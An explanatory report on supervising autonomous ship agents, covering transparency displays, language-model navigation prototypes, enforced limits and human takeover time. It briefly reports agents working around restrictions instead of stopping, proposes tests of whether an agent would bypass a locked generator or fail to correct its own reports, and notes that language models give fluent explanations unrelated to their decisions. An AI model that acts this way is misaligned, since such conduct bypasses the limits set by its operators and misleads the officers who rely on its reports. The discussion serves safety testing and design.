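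In one encounter, two ships approached from starboard. The route passed behind the first ship and then turned to port to leave more room for the second, but the students thought it passed ahead of both. The route was drawn correctly, but it didn't show where the other ships would be when the students' own ship reached each point. All seven students asked for a way to fast-forward the encounter. Four also wanted to know which COLREG rules the system had applied, and three wanted to know which ships it had considered.

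The certainty layer is the hardest to design. An officer who sees only a single figure such as "82 per cent confident" can't tell whether the doubt concerns the ferry's course or a faint echo nearby. If the agent marks the echo itself as uncertain, she knows where to point a camera.

### What 34 navigators understood

van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024), in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity*, tested this approach on 34 navigators. The navigators interpreted information from an autonomous collision and grounding avoidance system in 16 traffic situations. Four levels of transparency varied how much they could see of its decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data.

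The situations had two levels of complexity. In the team's earlier design work, a situation was complex if something, such as a buoy, prevented the ship from turning freely. The experiment measured navigators' workload, their situation awareness and how long they took to understand the system. Situation awareness has three levels: perceiving what is there (level 1), comprehending what it means (level 2) and projecting what will happen (level 3).

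| Measure | Effect of more transparency | Effect of more complex traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Situation awareness | Better | Worse in general |
| Comprehension (level 2) | Better | Transparency cancelled the harm |
| Mental workload | No increase | Worse |
| Time to understand the system's decisions and plans | Longer when the display showed its reasoning | Longer |

The comprehension result is the most encouraging, because officers most need help in complex traffic. The extra reading time matters more when there is less time to act. If reading the reasons takes 15 seconds, the Alder's officer loses about 2 per cent of her 14 minutes, but a student with one minute would lose a quarter of it. Van de Merwe and colleagues advise care in applying the principle to time-critical tasks.

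These findings partly match earlier research. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed 17 experiments from safety-critical fields. The review found that transparency helped situation awareness and performance without adding to workload, according to *Potential of explanations in enhancing trust* (Ranjan, Kulkarni and Musharraf, 2025).

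A later meta-analysis by Sargent, Walters and Wickens found that transparency made people faster and more accurate (cited in Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025, *Transparent systems, opaque results*). The navigators, by contrast, took longer when they could see the reasoning. The meta-analysis also found that transparency made people depend more on automation, which is useful only when the automation is right.

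Findings on simpler automation also may not apply to agents. In *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, Skraaning and Jamieson (2019) tested transparency in nuclear power plant simulators. They concluded that it could be a powerful remedy for the hidden influence of automation on individual components, but warned against assuming that it would work for agents.

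The 34 navigators showed how well they understood a system's decisions. An officer could fully understand the Alder's plan to pass behind the ferry and still not notice that the new track leads over a wooden boat.

### When extra information encourages complacency

More information can make people less careful. In *Transparency in human-agent teaming and its effect on complacent behavior*, Wright (2016) had participants supervise a simulated convoy of three vehicles. An agent called RoboLeader recommended route changes, some of which were wrong. Wright measured complacency by how often participants accepted the wrong ones.

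In the first experiment, participants had information about their current route but not the alternative. Seeing the agent's reasoning made them less complacent. When the display added information that created ambiguity, complacency increased again, performance fell and trust was less well calibrated. In the second experiment, participants had information about both routes. Seeing the agent's reasoning made little difference to complacency, but the added information again appeared to encourage it, and participants decided faster.

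A remote operator who depends on the agent for most of what she knows is more like the participants in the first experiment, while an officer on the bridge, with a window and a radar, is more like those in the second. If the findings apply at sea, an agent's reasons should help the remote operator more than the officer. Whether they apply is very uncertain, because choosing a convoy's route is quite different from avoiding a ship.

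Wright's results don't justify hiding uncertainty. The officer can't tell from "Radar quality 0.7" whether 0.7 is bad or what to do about it, so she may leave the matter to the agent. The message "Echo 2 miles to starboard: boat or wave?" is just as uncertain, but it gives her something to check.

A ship simulator study, *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance* (Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues, 2025), found a similar problem. Nautical students and licensed navigators used layers made up of labels, diagrams and simulations, and preferred the layers that helped them look ahead. But the layers didn't improve situation awareness at every level, and the researchers observed a tendency towards passive decision-making, possibly because officers who see an animation of the agent's plan working have little reason to think of another. Navigators' preferences are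 therefore a poor guide to which layers make them better supervisors.

Zhang and colleagues propose adapting the display to the operator. Software would estimate her state, including her workload, and choose what to explain and when. This might prevent overload, but it would give her one more automated system to misread. An officer who saw no warning about a faint echo would have to wonder whether the agent was sure what the echo was or had withheld the warning because she seemed too busy. It would be safer to keep the plan and any serious doubts permanently visible and let her call up the rest.

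### Rules, scores, alternatives and limits

The judgement layer can explain the same turn in several ways:

| Explanation | Example on the Alder | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| The rule applied | "Ferry crossing from starboard: give way" | Whether the agent has judged the encounter correctly |
| Feature-importance scores | "Ferry's bearing +12°, its speed +6°, visibility +2°" | Whether the turn is safe |
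| A rejected alternative | "Slowing to 10 knots would pass at 0.5 miles instead of 1.1" | Ways in which the alternative is better |
| What the agent can't judge | "Wooden boats beyond 1 mile may not be detected" | Limits that nobody has discovered |

The rule is the easiest for an officer to check because she already knows COLREG. It is less useful when several ships are involved or when the question is how far to turn.

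In machine learning, feature-importance scores show how much each input contributed to a model's output. In one common version, the scores add up to the difference between this output and the model's average output. If the agent turns 10 degrees on average and now proposes 30, the scores divide the extra 20 degrees among the inputs. They could help a developer discover that the agent relies on something irrelevant, such as the time of day. But an officer wants to know whether the ship will clear the ferry, and she can't learn that from a score such as "bearing +12°". Neither Jose and colleagues' study nor the experiment with 34 navigators tested such scores, so it would be premature to show them on a ship's bridge.

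Rejected alternatives suit the way people usually ask for reasons: why this and not that? Jose and colleagues built such explanations for a planner that gives every possible manoeuvre a cost and chooses the lowest. The cost is a sum of seven parts, including collision risk, compliance with COLREG and departures from the planned course and speed. The figures below are invented, and leave out parts that don't affect the comparison:

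| Part of the cost | Turn 30° to starboard | Slow to 10 knots | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision risk | 5 | 40 | −35 |
| COLREG | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leaving the planned course | 15 | 0 | +15 |
| Leaving the planned speed | 0 | 10 | −10 |
| Total | 20 | 50 | −30 |

The method finds the factor on which the chosen manoeuvre has the greatest advantage, here collision risk. It translates this into something an officer can picture, such as the passing distance, and inserts it into a fixed sentence. A fixed sentence is less flexible than free text from a language model, but it can't contain an invented reason.

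The explanation is short because it leaves out everything else, including the fact that slowing down would keep the Alder on course. By definition, the method selects only from the parts on which the agent's choice is better, so the explanation never includes reasons against the manoeuvre. Adding the alternative's greatest advantage would lengthen the explanation by one line and give the officer a fairer comparison.

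Jose and colleagues showed four experienced officers videos of four encounters that included the explanations. The officers generally found the explanations useful, and one said they could help in complex encounters with several ships. Another hardly looked at them in a simple encounter because the planned track was clear enough. The ratings also suggested that explanations could add to workload.

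In an encounter with two ships ahead, three of the four officers rejected the agent's manoeuvre. They wanted to talk to the other ships and choose an alternative that broke a COLREG rule. The explanation didn't persuade them to accept whatever the agent proposed. But the simulated vessel was a highly manoeuvrable boat eight metres long, and the officers could pause and rewind the video. The researchers also assumed that the agent knew exactly where every other vessel was, so the officers never had to notice that it had missed one.

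Only one of these explanations, a plain statement of what the agent can't judge, directly warns of such a gap. It also fits Lynch's principle that operators should know what each system can and can't do. The agent should show it when it is relevant to the manoeuvre, for instance when the Alder is about to turn towards fishing grounds. Operators would soon stop noticing a permanent warning that small boats may go undetected.

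*Comparing levels and types of situational awareness* (Daronnat et al., 2022) found that descriptive explanations had a more positive effect on participants than prescriptive ones. This gives some support to telling an officer what the agent sees as well as what it recommends, though the study wasn't about ships.

### People who don't supervise the agent

Veitch and Alsos (2021), in *Human-Centered Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Marine Autonomous Surface Vehicles*, argue that explanation methods designed for expert users don't necessarily work for passengers, other vessels and remote operators. Ranjan and colleagues report that Veitch and Alsos want explanations to show what the AI can and can't do in a way that suits each group.

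The Alder's developers may want the scores and the raw sensor data. Its remote officer needs the plan and its main uncertainties within seconds. The ferry's crew can't see either display, and mainly need to know that the Alder has detected them and will pass behind them. A passenger on an autonomous ferry may only want to know why it has stopped.

COLREG already requires ships to signal some of their actions to other crews. A ship that turns to starboard within sight of another gives one short blast on its whistle. Where circumstances allow, a change of course should also be large enough for the other crew to notice readily. An agent may therefore have to take a slightly longer route so that other crews can easily understand what it is doing.

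### Does an explanation make trust more justified?

Explanations improve understanding more reliably than they improve trust. Ranjan and colleagues reviewed 25 studies of self-driving cars and other automated road vehicles. Explanations significantly improved understanding in every case they examined, and generally increased trust too, though not always significantly.

Most of the road studies compared people's questionnaire answers with and without explanations. This can show that trust rose, but not that the increase was justified. Ranjan and colleagues also note a lack of validation of how explanations affect trust in autonomous vessels.

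Pharmer and colleagues came closer to a proper test by including wrong advice. In their second experiment, 56 psychology students steered a ship on a screen to avoid one other vessel. A decision aid recommended turning left or right in 32 of the 40 encounters, and 8 of those recommendations were wrong. Half the students also saw the aid's confidence level.

| | With confidence shown | Without |
|---|---|---|
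| Correct turn advice followed | 76.2% | 74.5% |
| Wrong turn advice followed | 60.6% | 51.3% |
| d′, calculated from these averages | 0.44 | 0.63 |

Both groups were poor at telling sound advice from unsound (measured by d′), and the group that saw the confidence figures did slightly worse. Neither difference in how often they followed advice was statistically significant. For wrong advice, the 95 per cent interval for the display's effect runs from about 8 percentage points less compliance to 26 points more, so the display could have been mildly helpful or seriously harmful.

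It was also a poor example of transparency. It showed 65 to 69 per cent confidence for the hardest encounters, where the aid was right 59 per cent of the time, and 75 to 80 per cent for the easiest, where the aid was always right. A better-calibrated figure might have helped more.

Students who followed the wrong advice passed the other ship at more than twice the distance of those who rejected it. The aid's advice was also based on efficiency and the collision rules, so it could be wrong overall without being the more dangerous choice. The experiment is therefore a weak test of whether people can catch a dangerous mistake.

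The first experiment was more promising. Its 72 students learned beforehand that the aid took the collision rules into account. They followed 61 per cent of its correct advice to turn left and 68 per cent of its wrong advice, compared with 48 and 85 per cent in an earlier study. We would expect both changes if trust had become better justified. However, the aid's algorithm had changed as well as the instructions. Pharmer and colleagues also report the earlier figure for left-turn advice as 63 per cent elsewhere, which would leave no improvement in how often students followed that advice.

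To find out whether an explanation improves judgement, researchers need to give people both sound and unsound advice, with and without the explanation, and record what they do. The invented figures below show why both kinds of advice are necessary:

| Effect of the explanation | Sound advice accepted | Unsound advice accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 80% | 50% | 0.84 |
| Improves judgement | 90% | 25% | 1.96 |
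| Only persuades | 90% | 70% | 0.76 |
| Mostly makes people cautious | 65% | 30% | 0.91 |

If the agent were always right in the experiment, the results could not distinguish an explanation that improves judgement from one that only persuades. Trust ratings might rise by the same amount for both. The study with seven students included weak suggestions in four of its eight encounters, but the paper reports ratings and comments rather than how often the students followed those suggestions. On average, the students rated the system's trustworthiness at 58 out of 100 and their comfort with relying on it for critical decisions at 44.

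A good experiment would also include a dummy explanation, which sounds reasonable but has nothing to do with how the agent chose. If people accept unsound advice as often with the dummy as with the real explanation, they may be persuaded mostly by its fluency. Researchers should also vary the type of mistake. A wrong COLREG label would appear in the explanation, but if the agent missed a boat, it would work out every score, distance and rule on the display as if the boat weren't there. A clear explanation could then make the wrong turn look safer.

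Such experiments need many more people than most maritime studies have had. In Pharmer and colleagues' second experiment, which had about 28 people in each group, the groups differed by 9 points in how often they followed wrong advice. If that difference were real, researchers would need about 180 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. They would need fewer if each navigator judged similar encounters both with and without explanations.

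### What the Code asks for

IMO's Code has one sentence on transparency in system design (section 9.13), which says that transparency should be maintained "for systems operations and decision-making processes". The section on software (10.4) goes further and says that software should be transparent and explainable throughout its operational life, "for all decision-making processes".

Taken literally, that is very demanding. A planner that adds up seven costs can show exactly how it reached its choice, but a neural network that classifies an echo as a wave has no comparable sum to show. An explanation of the network's decision is often an approximation, which may be wrong. The Code doesn't specify how accurate an explanation has to be.

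The rest of section 10.4 aims more modestly for "relevant personnel" to have an appropriate understanding of the technology, how people developed it and how it operates. It mentions auditable methods, data sources and design documents, which are more useful to an inspector than to an officer with a ferry 14 minutes away. A company might satisfy much of this with good manuals and training.

Other parts of the Code come closer to what an officer needs. Crew and remote operators should be able to interpret the system's outputs and verify its decisions "as appropriate". The software should give them "accurate, timely, sufficient and unambiguous information", which fits Wright's findings well. The requirement for "sufficient" information is harder to meet, because an officer can't tell from the display alone whether the agent has left something out.

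The Code also says logs should contain enough detail to reconstruct the ship's operations, including automated decisions where applicable, and that the company should keep the data for at least 30 days. Investigators could then learn what the agent had detected and which alternatives it had rejected. The log should also record what was on the officer's screen, since an explanation she never saw couldn't have helped her.

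None of these provisions requires evidence that explanations help people catch errors. But under the Code, remote operators should take part in validating the system in "real-case scenarios" before certification. At that stage, a flag state could ask for a simulator trial that mixes sound and unsound manoeuvres, and set limits in advance on how many unsound ones operators may accept and how many sound ones they may reject.

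## What changes when the agent runs on a language model?

An agent that runs on a language model can respond to things its designers never listed, such as a flag that warns of divers, but the limits of its competence are harder to define and test. A language model is software that learns to produce text from huge amounts of existing text. A vision-language model also accepts images. Most maritime systems of this kind are prototypes, and the evidence about them comes mainly from simulators, exam questions and photographs of one harbour.

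### Why the limit is harder to find

The B ZERO project could list 15 conditions for its agent because the agent had one job. A language model will accept almost any request. If the Alder's master asks whether to slow down for fog, when the tide turns at the next port, and whether the cargo in one container is dangerous when wet, the agent will probably answer all three. A company that has tested the agent only on the fog question knows little about how reliable the other two answers are.

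A language model's answers can also vary with the wording of the prompt (the text it receives). In *Are LLMs Ready for COLREGs?*, Silwal and Dubey (2025) gave ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Claude five encounters with several vessels, each described in a minimal, a moderate and a detailed prompt, and ran ten trials of each. ChatGPT and Claude generally avoided collisions, while DeepSeek was sensitive to how clear the prompt was. None followed COLREG consistently. The longer prompts also gave more information, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of wording. Still, a language model may turn differently when it receives the same bearings and speeds again, whereas a conventional collision-avoidance program normally makes the same turn each time.

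Newer models are much better, but they still aren't fully consistent. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The best five answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8 per cent when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than with text. The test consists of questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so it exaggerates how often models fail at ordinary tasks.

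A language model can generate equally fluent explanations for wrong and right decisions. Jose and colleagues built explanations directly from the planner's costs, but a language model generates its explanation the same way it generates any other text, so the reasons in it may have played no part in the decision.

### Choosing a turn

*CORALL* (Agyei, Sarhadi and Naeem, 2026) describes an agent that uses a small language model, GPT-4.1 Nano, to choose how to avoid other ships. Once a second, ordinary software sends the model a short text listing each vessel's distance, bearing, closest point of approach, time until that point, and risk score from 0 to 1. The model names a COLREG rule, chooses between turning to starboard, turning to port and holding course, and gives a brief explanation. Ordinary software then steers the ship.

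In simulation, the agent avoided a collision in all 22 Imazu scenarios, and the model took 0.64 seconds on average to decide. This is a good result, but the agent treated half a nautical mile as a comfortable passing distance, and B ZERO's system would have called an officer at three times that distance. Agyei and colleagues note that they inferred compliance with COLREG from the ship's behaviour and did not verify it formally. OpenAI offers GPT-4.1 Nano as an online service, so an agent that relied on it could not make decisions when the ship had no internet connection.

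One of the paper's examples shows why a fluent explanation is weak evidence that a decision is sound. In a head-on encounter, the model received a time to the closest point of approach of −9 seconds, which should mean that the ships had already passed that point and were moving apart. The model still called the risk critical, wrote "immediate action required" and ordered a turn to starboard. The risk score probably contributed to this, because its formula treats a ship that was closest nine seconds ago like one that will be closest in nine seconds. The paper presents the decision as correct. The researchers may have chosen the wrong moment to illustrate, but an officer who read only the explanation would have had no reason to doubt it.

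### Passing an exam

MARTIAN advises officers instead of steering. Ren, Chen and Weng describe it in *Deploying Efficient LLM Agents on Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (2026). It has 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it has learned, and is small enough to run on a computer aboard. The researchers trained it on 21,800 maritime instructions and answers that included the reasoning. They then gave it a multiple-choice exam on what an officer of the watch should know, with and without a search tool that adds relevant documents to the prompt:

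| | Without document search | With document search |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 73.2% | 81.2% |
| COLREG questions | 78.5% | 77.4% |

Without the search tool, MARTIAN did better on the COLREG questions than a general model five times its size, but it still got more than one in five wrong. A multiple-choice exam also lists the right answer among the options, which a real encounter doesn't.

Document search helped with facts but not with COLREG, where performance fell by 1.2 percentage points. Ren and colleagues think the extra text interferes with the model's reasoning, though a drop that small could easily be chance. They propose keeping rules and facts apart, but leave a mechanism for switching between them to future work. If they are right, making an agent more competent at one task can make it less competent at another, so the company would have to retest every function after adding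 a document library.

Speed is another limit. MARTIAN takes 22.4 milliseconds for each token (a word or part of a word), so an answer of 200 tokens takes about four and a half seconds. This is fast enough for most advice on the open sea.

### Recognising a diver's flag

Conventional collision-avoidance software can treat a buoy with a diver's flag as a small obstacle and pass close to it. A seafarer knows that somebody may be under the water. Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation models on the bridge*, tested whether vision-language models could supply this knowledge during the time between an alert and an operator's takeover. Their system, Semantic Lookout, works like this:

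1. Software marks the parts of a camera image that show water.
2. It draws up to 15 short, straight routes that stay on the water and at least 40 pixels from anything else.
3. The model receives the image with the routes numbered and picks one, or picks 0 to hold position. It also states what it sees, what this implies and what to do, in up to 15 words each.
4. The vessel follows the route at one knot until the operator takes over with a joystick or the alert ends.

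The researchers tested a range of models on 40 harbour images, ten for each of four hazards: diver's flags, people in the water, fires, and signs such as "keep out". They used image-editing AI to add the fires and signs. Another language model then scored each model's description from 0 to 1 by comparing it with one written by a human.

The best model averaged a score of 0.87 but took 59 seconds, while a faster one averaged 0.83 in under six seconds. The difference in time matters more than the difference in score, because at 13 knots the Alder would travel about 400 metres while waiting for the slower model and about 40 metres while waiting for the faster one.

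To judge the choice of route, Christensen and colleagues asked at least 11 people per image which routes were acceptable and which was best. They ran each model three times per image and took the majority choice:

| Method | Chose an acceptable route | Chose one of the most favoured routes |
|---|---|---|
| Best model | 68% | 48% |
| Always take the route furthest to starboard | 50% | 13% |
| Always hold position | 45% | 38% |

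The researchers conclude that models find it harder to choose a safe route than to describe a hazard. That seems likely, but the two tasks were scored differently, because a vague description could earn part of a point while a route was either acceptable or not. With only 40 images, the model's advantage over the simple rules is also uncertain. The 95 per cent interval for its acceptable choices is 52 to 80 per cent, which overlaps the interval of 35 to 65 per cent for always going to starboard.

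Nearly two-thirds of the answers about diver's flags were among the worst quarter of all answers, compared with about 1 per cent of those about fires. In this worst quarter, the models averaged 0.16 for recognising the hazard and 0.33 for the action they recommended. In some cases, the model missed the flag or mistook it for an ordinary buoy but still advised the vessel to slow down or keep clear. An operator who read that advice could reasonably think the model had recognised the flag.

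The researchers simulated what would happen next in the ten fire scenes. After a minute, the model's choices had taken the vessel an average of 3.5 metres further from the fire, whereas keeping its course would have brought it 4.3 metres closer. More than half of the total gain came from one scene, in which the vessel ended up 19.5 metres further away. In the worst scene, it ended up slightly closer to the fire.

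The team also ran the system five times on a real vessel with a diver's flag nearby. In one run, the model identified the flag, inferred that divers might be present and chose a route along the middle of the channel. The researchers triggered the alerts by hand, and the model took about 30 seconds to respond. The parts of the system worked together on the water, but five runs with one type of hazard aren't enough to tell how often the model would be right.

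The models in this study date from 2025, and current ones would probably score higher. Kelly and colleagues' results suggest that current models are still most likely to fail on small visual details.

### Talking to other ships

A language model could also answer the radio. Officers often use it to agree on who will do what when COLREG leaves room for doubt, which an unmanned ship can't do without such a system. For their 2022 master's thesis, *Automation Transparency For Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships Through Conversational User Interfaces*, Hodne and Skåden had the language model GPT-3 answer questions about a ship's status, decisions and intentions from a written description of its surroundings. Nine ship officers and traffic service operators tried it in scenarios that included an adaptation of the collision between the Scot Carrier and the Karin Høj. The tests suggested that the conversations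 gave them a sense of the ship's situation, but didn't show that their understanding was correct.

Hodne, Skåden and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational user interfaces for maritime autonomous surface ships*, tested a working prototype in a ship simulator. Its answers were coherent, but participants found it less trustworthy than a human officer. The researchers identified three main causes: some of its answers were wrong because it had no connection to the system that would steer the ship, its speech lacked human intonation, and it seemed unable to collaborate.

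The participants' distrust was therefore partly justified. A more natural voice might have raised their trust without making the answers more accurate, moving them towards over-trust. The wrong answers are the more serious problem, because the other ship may act on them. If the Alder's radio agent says it will pass behind a ferry while its navigation agent plans to pass ahead, the ferry's crew would be safer with no answer. The radio agent should take every statement about the ship's intentions from the current plan, and if the plan doesn't cover a question, it should say that it can't answer.

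### Manuals, machinery and navigation warnings

Other projects use language models to read documents. *Dynamic Decision Support Systems* (Benta, Orbán and Deselnicu, 2026) proposes an assistant that works offline and uses the ship's technical manuals, safety sheets for its cargo and the regulations for its route. If the assistant shows the passage it relied on, an engineer can check its answer more easily than one from the model's memory.

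If an engineer asked why a generator was running hot, a machinery agent might fetch the temperature readings, run a fault detector, look up the likely causes and draft a work order. Each step depends on the one before. If each of the four were right 95 per cent of the time, and errors were independent, the whole chain would be right only about 81 per cent of the time. The engineer would see a tidy work order whether or not the steps behind it were right.

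The UK Hydrographic Office and the software company Marine AI have started an eight-month project to make official navigation texts usable by autonomous ships, according to Ship Management International's *World-first project launched in Plymouth to teach autonomous vessels to ‘read’*. A language model will process sailing directions and radio navigation warnings and pass the information to the software that controls the vessel. This could fill a gap, since much of what officers know about a coast exists only as prose. But if the model reads "north of the buoy" as "south of the buoy", the control software will receive a precise but false position for a hazard. The software could then work as designed with bad data, as the Royal Majesty's autopilot did. A person could compare each extracted position with the original text before the ship uses it.

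### Instructions and enforced limits

A company can write a limit into the model's instructions or have separate software enforce it. An instruction such as "keep well clear of divers" is easy to add and can cover things that no instrument measures. But the model has to recognise that the instruction applies and follow it. In October 2026 Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its agents had sometimes worked around restrictions instead of stopping.

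Separate software doesn't depend on the model's cooperation, but it can enforce only what it can detect:

| Limit | Instruction to the model | Enforcement by separate software | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed in fog | "Stay below 7 knots" | The engine controller refuses higher speeds | The visibility sensor may miss a fog bank ahead |
| Machine under repair | "Don't start it" | The start command stays blocked until an engineer removes the lock | Somebody may forget to set the lock |
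| Voyage plan | "Ask the master before changing it" | The agent has no permission to edit the plan | The master may approve a change without reading it |
| COLREG | "Follow the rules" | A rule checker rejects a turn to port in a head-on meeting | The checker can't judge good seamanship |

The two kinds of limit also need different tests. An engineer can inspect the few lines of code that cap the speed and try every setting. To test an instruction, the company has to sample situations and wordings. By the earlier calculation, it would need about 30,000 independent trials without a violation to show that the model breaks the instruction less than once in 10,000 trials.

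Semantic Lookout limits the model through both its prompt and separate software. The prompt advises the model to hold position when uncertain, which works only if the model recognises its uncertainty. The software restricts the model to a set of numbered routes, so it can't edit the voyage plan. It also can't steer across land, provided that the system's first step has identified the water correctly. If the model takes too long, returns an unusable reply or has no routes to choose from, the vessel holds its position and notifies the operator.

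None of these checks catches a valid but wrong choice, such as a route that passes right beside the diver's flag. Christensen and colleagues point out that holding position isn't always safe either, because a ship that stops in a busy traffic lane creates a new problem.

A rule checker could catch some wrong choices. Verma, Varghese and colleagues (2025) turned COLREG into a tree of rules that people can audit, including which rule takes priority when two conflict. *Hybrid Agentic AI Framework for COLREGs-Compliant Autonomous Surface Vessel Navigation* (Silwal, 2026) found in simulations that prompting alone was not reliable enough. Telling the model how an encounter had developed over time improved its decisions, and a language model combined with rule-based checks handled complex encounters while complying with COLREG.

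If the checker can tell a good turn from a bad one, ordinary software could use the same rules to choose the turn, and the language model would add little. The model is most useful where no rule exists, as with an improvised warning sign, but the checker can't help in those cases.

One option is to let the language model change the ship's behavior only in ways that make it more cautious. Conventional software would handle encounters with other ships. The model could request a lower speed, a wider berth or an officer's attention, but it could not raise a speed limit or cancel an alert. Its mistakes would then usually delay the ship rather than endanger it. The conventional software would still have to check each request, because slowing down or turning away can be dangerous when another ship is close. It should use its own sensor data for this check, because if it relied on the model's description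 of the scene, it would miss any boat the model had missed.

### What the agent should do at its limit

No list of limits will cover everything someone might ask a language model to do, so its behaviour in unlisted situations matters more than it does for a simpler agent. It should say what it doesn't know, stop or choose a safe option, hand over early, and report its own errors. The company can test each of these behaviours, but it also needs matching cases in which the agent should carry on as normal, because otherwise an agent that always called for help would pass every test.

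| Behaviour | Test case | Matching case |
|---|---|---|
| Says what it doesn't know | A post hides the flag on a buoy, and the operator asks what the buoy marks | The flag is in plain view |
| Stops or chooses a safe option | The only quick way to restore power is to start a locked generator | An unlocked generator is available |
| Hands over early | Fog thickens steadily towards the agent's limit | The fog thins before the limit |
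| Reports its own errors | The agent has reported a valve closed, but the valve then fails to close | The valve closes |

For the first behaviour, testers can also edit the flag out of an image and compare the agent's answers to the two versions. If the agent recommends keeping clear in the same words both times, its advice is not evidence that it saw the flag. Another method is to ask the same question in ten different wordings. If the answers disagree, separate software can call an officer even if the agent expressed no doubt. Agreement is less informative, because the agent may mistake the flag for a buoy all ten times.

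A test of whether the agent will stop should give it a strong reason to continue. An agent that respects a lock when nothing is at stake may look for a way around it when the ship has no power. Testers should use a simulator and give the agent a way to bypass the lock, such as an emergency start command. The agent passes if it doesn't use the command and reports that it needs an engineer. A real ship should also block the command.

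Testers should measure whether the agent hands over control with more time left than the operator may need. They should include a few problems the agent can't foresee, such as a sudden camera failure, to see whether it calls the operator at once or first spends a minute trying to fix the problem.

Testing whether an agent reports its errors requires a record that the agent can't edit. Testers can let it report that a valve is closed, have the valve fail, and then ask for a general summary of the ship's condition. The agent should correct its earlier report without being asked about the valve. On a working ship, the company could likewise compare the agent's reports with logged commands and sensor readings.

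Even if an agent passed 40 independent tests of one behaviour, its true failure rate could still be about 7 per cent. The supplier of an online model may also replace it while the ship is at sea. The company should therefore insist on a fixed version and repeat the tests before accepting a new one. The new version would begin again in silent running.

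## Can a person take over in time, and stay able to?

A person can probably take over in time if the agent alerts them several minutes before anyone has to act and they have only one ship to think about. This is less likely if the agent gives no warning, if several ships need help at once, or if the person has hardly steered a ship for a year. Most of the evidence comes from small simulator studies and from captains' own estimates of how fast they react.

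### The override and the person who uses it

Under IMO's Code, the people who manage an autonomous ship should be able to understand, check and override its systems. To help them, the software should show at any time how each task is progressing.

The navigation override should be simple, work immediately and be independent of the system it controls. A stop button that sends its command through the agent's software may fail along with the agent. Even a well-designed override is useless to a remote operator while the link to the ship is down.

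The word "immediately" applies to the control, not the person. An officer can press a button within a second of hearing an alarm and still not know which way to turn. The Code therefore also calls for "ample time and sufficient information" for people to become aware of the situation and assume responsibility, but it gives no figure for ample time.

When control moves between a ship and a centre, only one of them should be able to use it at a time, and both should show which one has it. The ship should never be without control during the transfer. These rules would address the confusion aboard the John S. McCain about which console had the steering.

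An override is also useless if the automation acts before anyone can object. The cruise ship Viking Sky lost all propulsion in a storm off Norway in 2019 after its generators shut down automatically because of low lubricating oil. Working from early reports, Porathe (2023) argues in *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships* that the crew should have been able to postpone the shutdown and risk damaging the engines, since the ship was close to land.

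### Watching a system that rarely fails

*Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, describes the difficulty behind these rules. Designers automate a task partly because people make mistakes, but they leave people to handle the parts the designers couldn't automate, which are often the hardest. As the automation improves, people get less practice at those parts and have less reason to pay attention.

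If an agent needs a person to take over once in every 2,000 hours of sailing, an officer who stands watch eight hours a day, 180 days a year, would take over about twice in three years. She would learn from nearly all her time on watch that the agent didn't need her. An agent that needed help every day would be worse at its job, but she would stay in practice at taking over.

Porathe expects the same problem in remote operations centres, where an operator may sit idle for a long time and then have to handle an alarm from a ship she hasn't been following. *Command and Control of Unmanned Vessels*, a paper on operators who monitor several ships, warns that if a complex and opaque system fails suddenly, an overloaded operator may be unable to work out what is wrong and recover in time. Zhang and colleagues reviewed 100 studies and found that operators' unsafe actions were concentrated in handovers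 and emergencies.

They also distinguish two jobs for a supervising operator. A backup operator follows the ship's information and decides for herself whether to take over, while a passive operator stands by until the system alerts her. The passive job suits how long people can concentrate better, but it works only if the agent detects that it needs help. If the agent has misclassified a boat as a wave, only a backup operator has a chance of noticing, and to do so she has to stay alert through hundreds of uneventful hours.

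Under the Code, watchkeeping duties should be designed "to maintain operational attentiveness", but the company chooses the method. Porathe suggests scheduling operators so that each shift mixes quiet ocean passages with port entrances and narrow channels. This seems sensible because operators would get regular practice and fewer long stretches with nothing to do.

### Four minutes to respond

Under Rødseth and colleagues' condition, an operator can leave the controls only if her longest response time is shorter than the time the automation can cope alone. If two ships approach head-on at 15 knots each, the distance between them shrinks by half a nautical mile a minute, so ships 3 nautical miles apart will meet in six minutes. If the avoiding turn takes two minutes, four remain to alert the operator and for her to understand the situation and decide what to do.

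The officer might spend them like this (the times are invented):

| Step | Time taken | Time left before the turn must start |
|---|---|---|
| The agent sounds the alert | – | 4 min |
| She notices it and reaches the controls | 1 min | 3 min |
| She finds the other ship and works out what it is doing | 1 min 30 s | 1 min 30 s |
| She chooses a turn and checks that the way is clear | 45 s | 45 s |

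She has 45 seconds to spare. If the agent first spent a minute trying to solve the problem itself, she would be 15 seconds too late.

To find real response times, Wróbel, Formela and colleagues surveyed 47 ships' masters for *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* (2025). They reasoned that an ordinary ship already looks autonomous to its master, because it runs without him until the officer of the watch calls him to the bridge. He then has to find out what is happening and take control, much as he would if an agent had called.

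On average, the masters estimated that they needed 2.9 minutes to reach the bridge and understand the situation in an emergency, and 6.1 minutes for a routine call. The average emergency response would fit into the four minutes, but Rødseth and colleagues' condition applies to the longest response. The longest emergency estimate was 10 minutes, and nine of the 47 masters estimated five minutes.

The table below shows how far apart the two ships should be when the agent calls, if the turn still needs two minutes:

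| Response time | Basis | Distance when the agent must call |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | Rough figure for someone awake but busy | 1.5 nautical miles |
| 2.9 minutes | Masters' average in an emergency | 2.5 nautical miles |
| 5 minutes | Nine of the 47 masters | 3.5 nautical miles |
| 10 minutes | Longest estimate for an emergency | 6 nautical miles |
| 20 minutes | Rough figure for a sleeping crew | 11 nautical miles |

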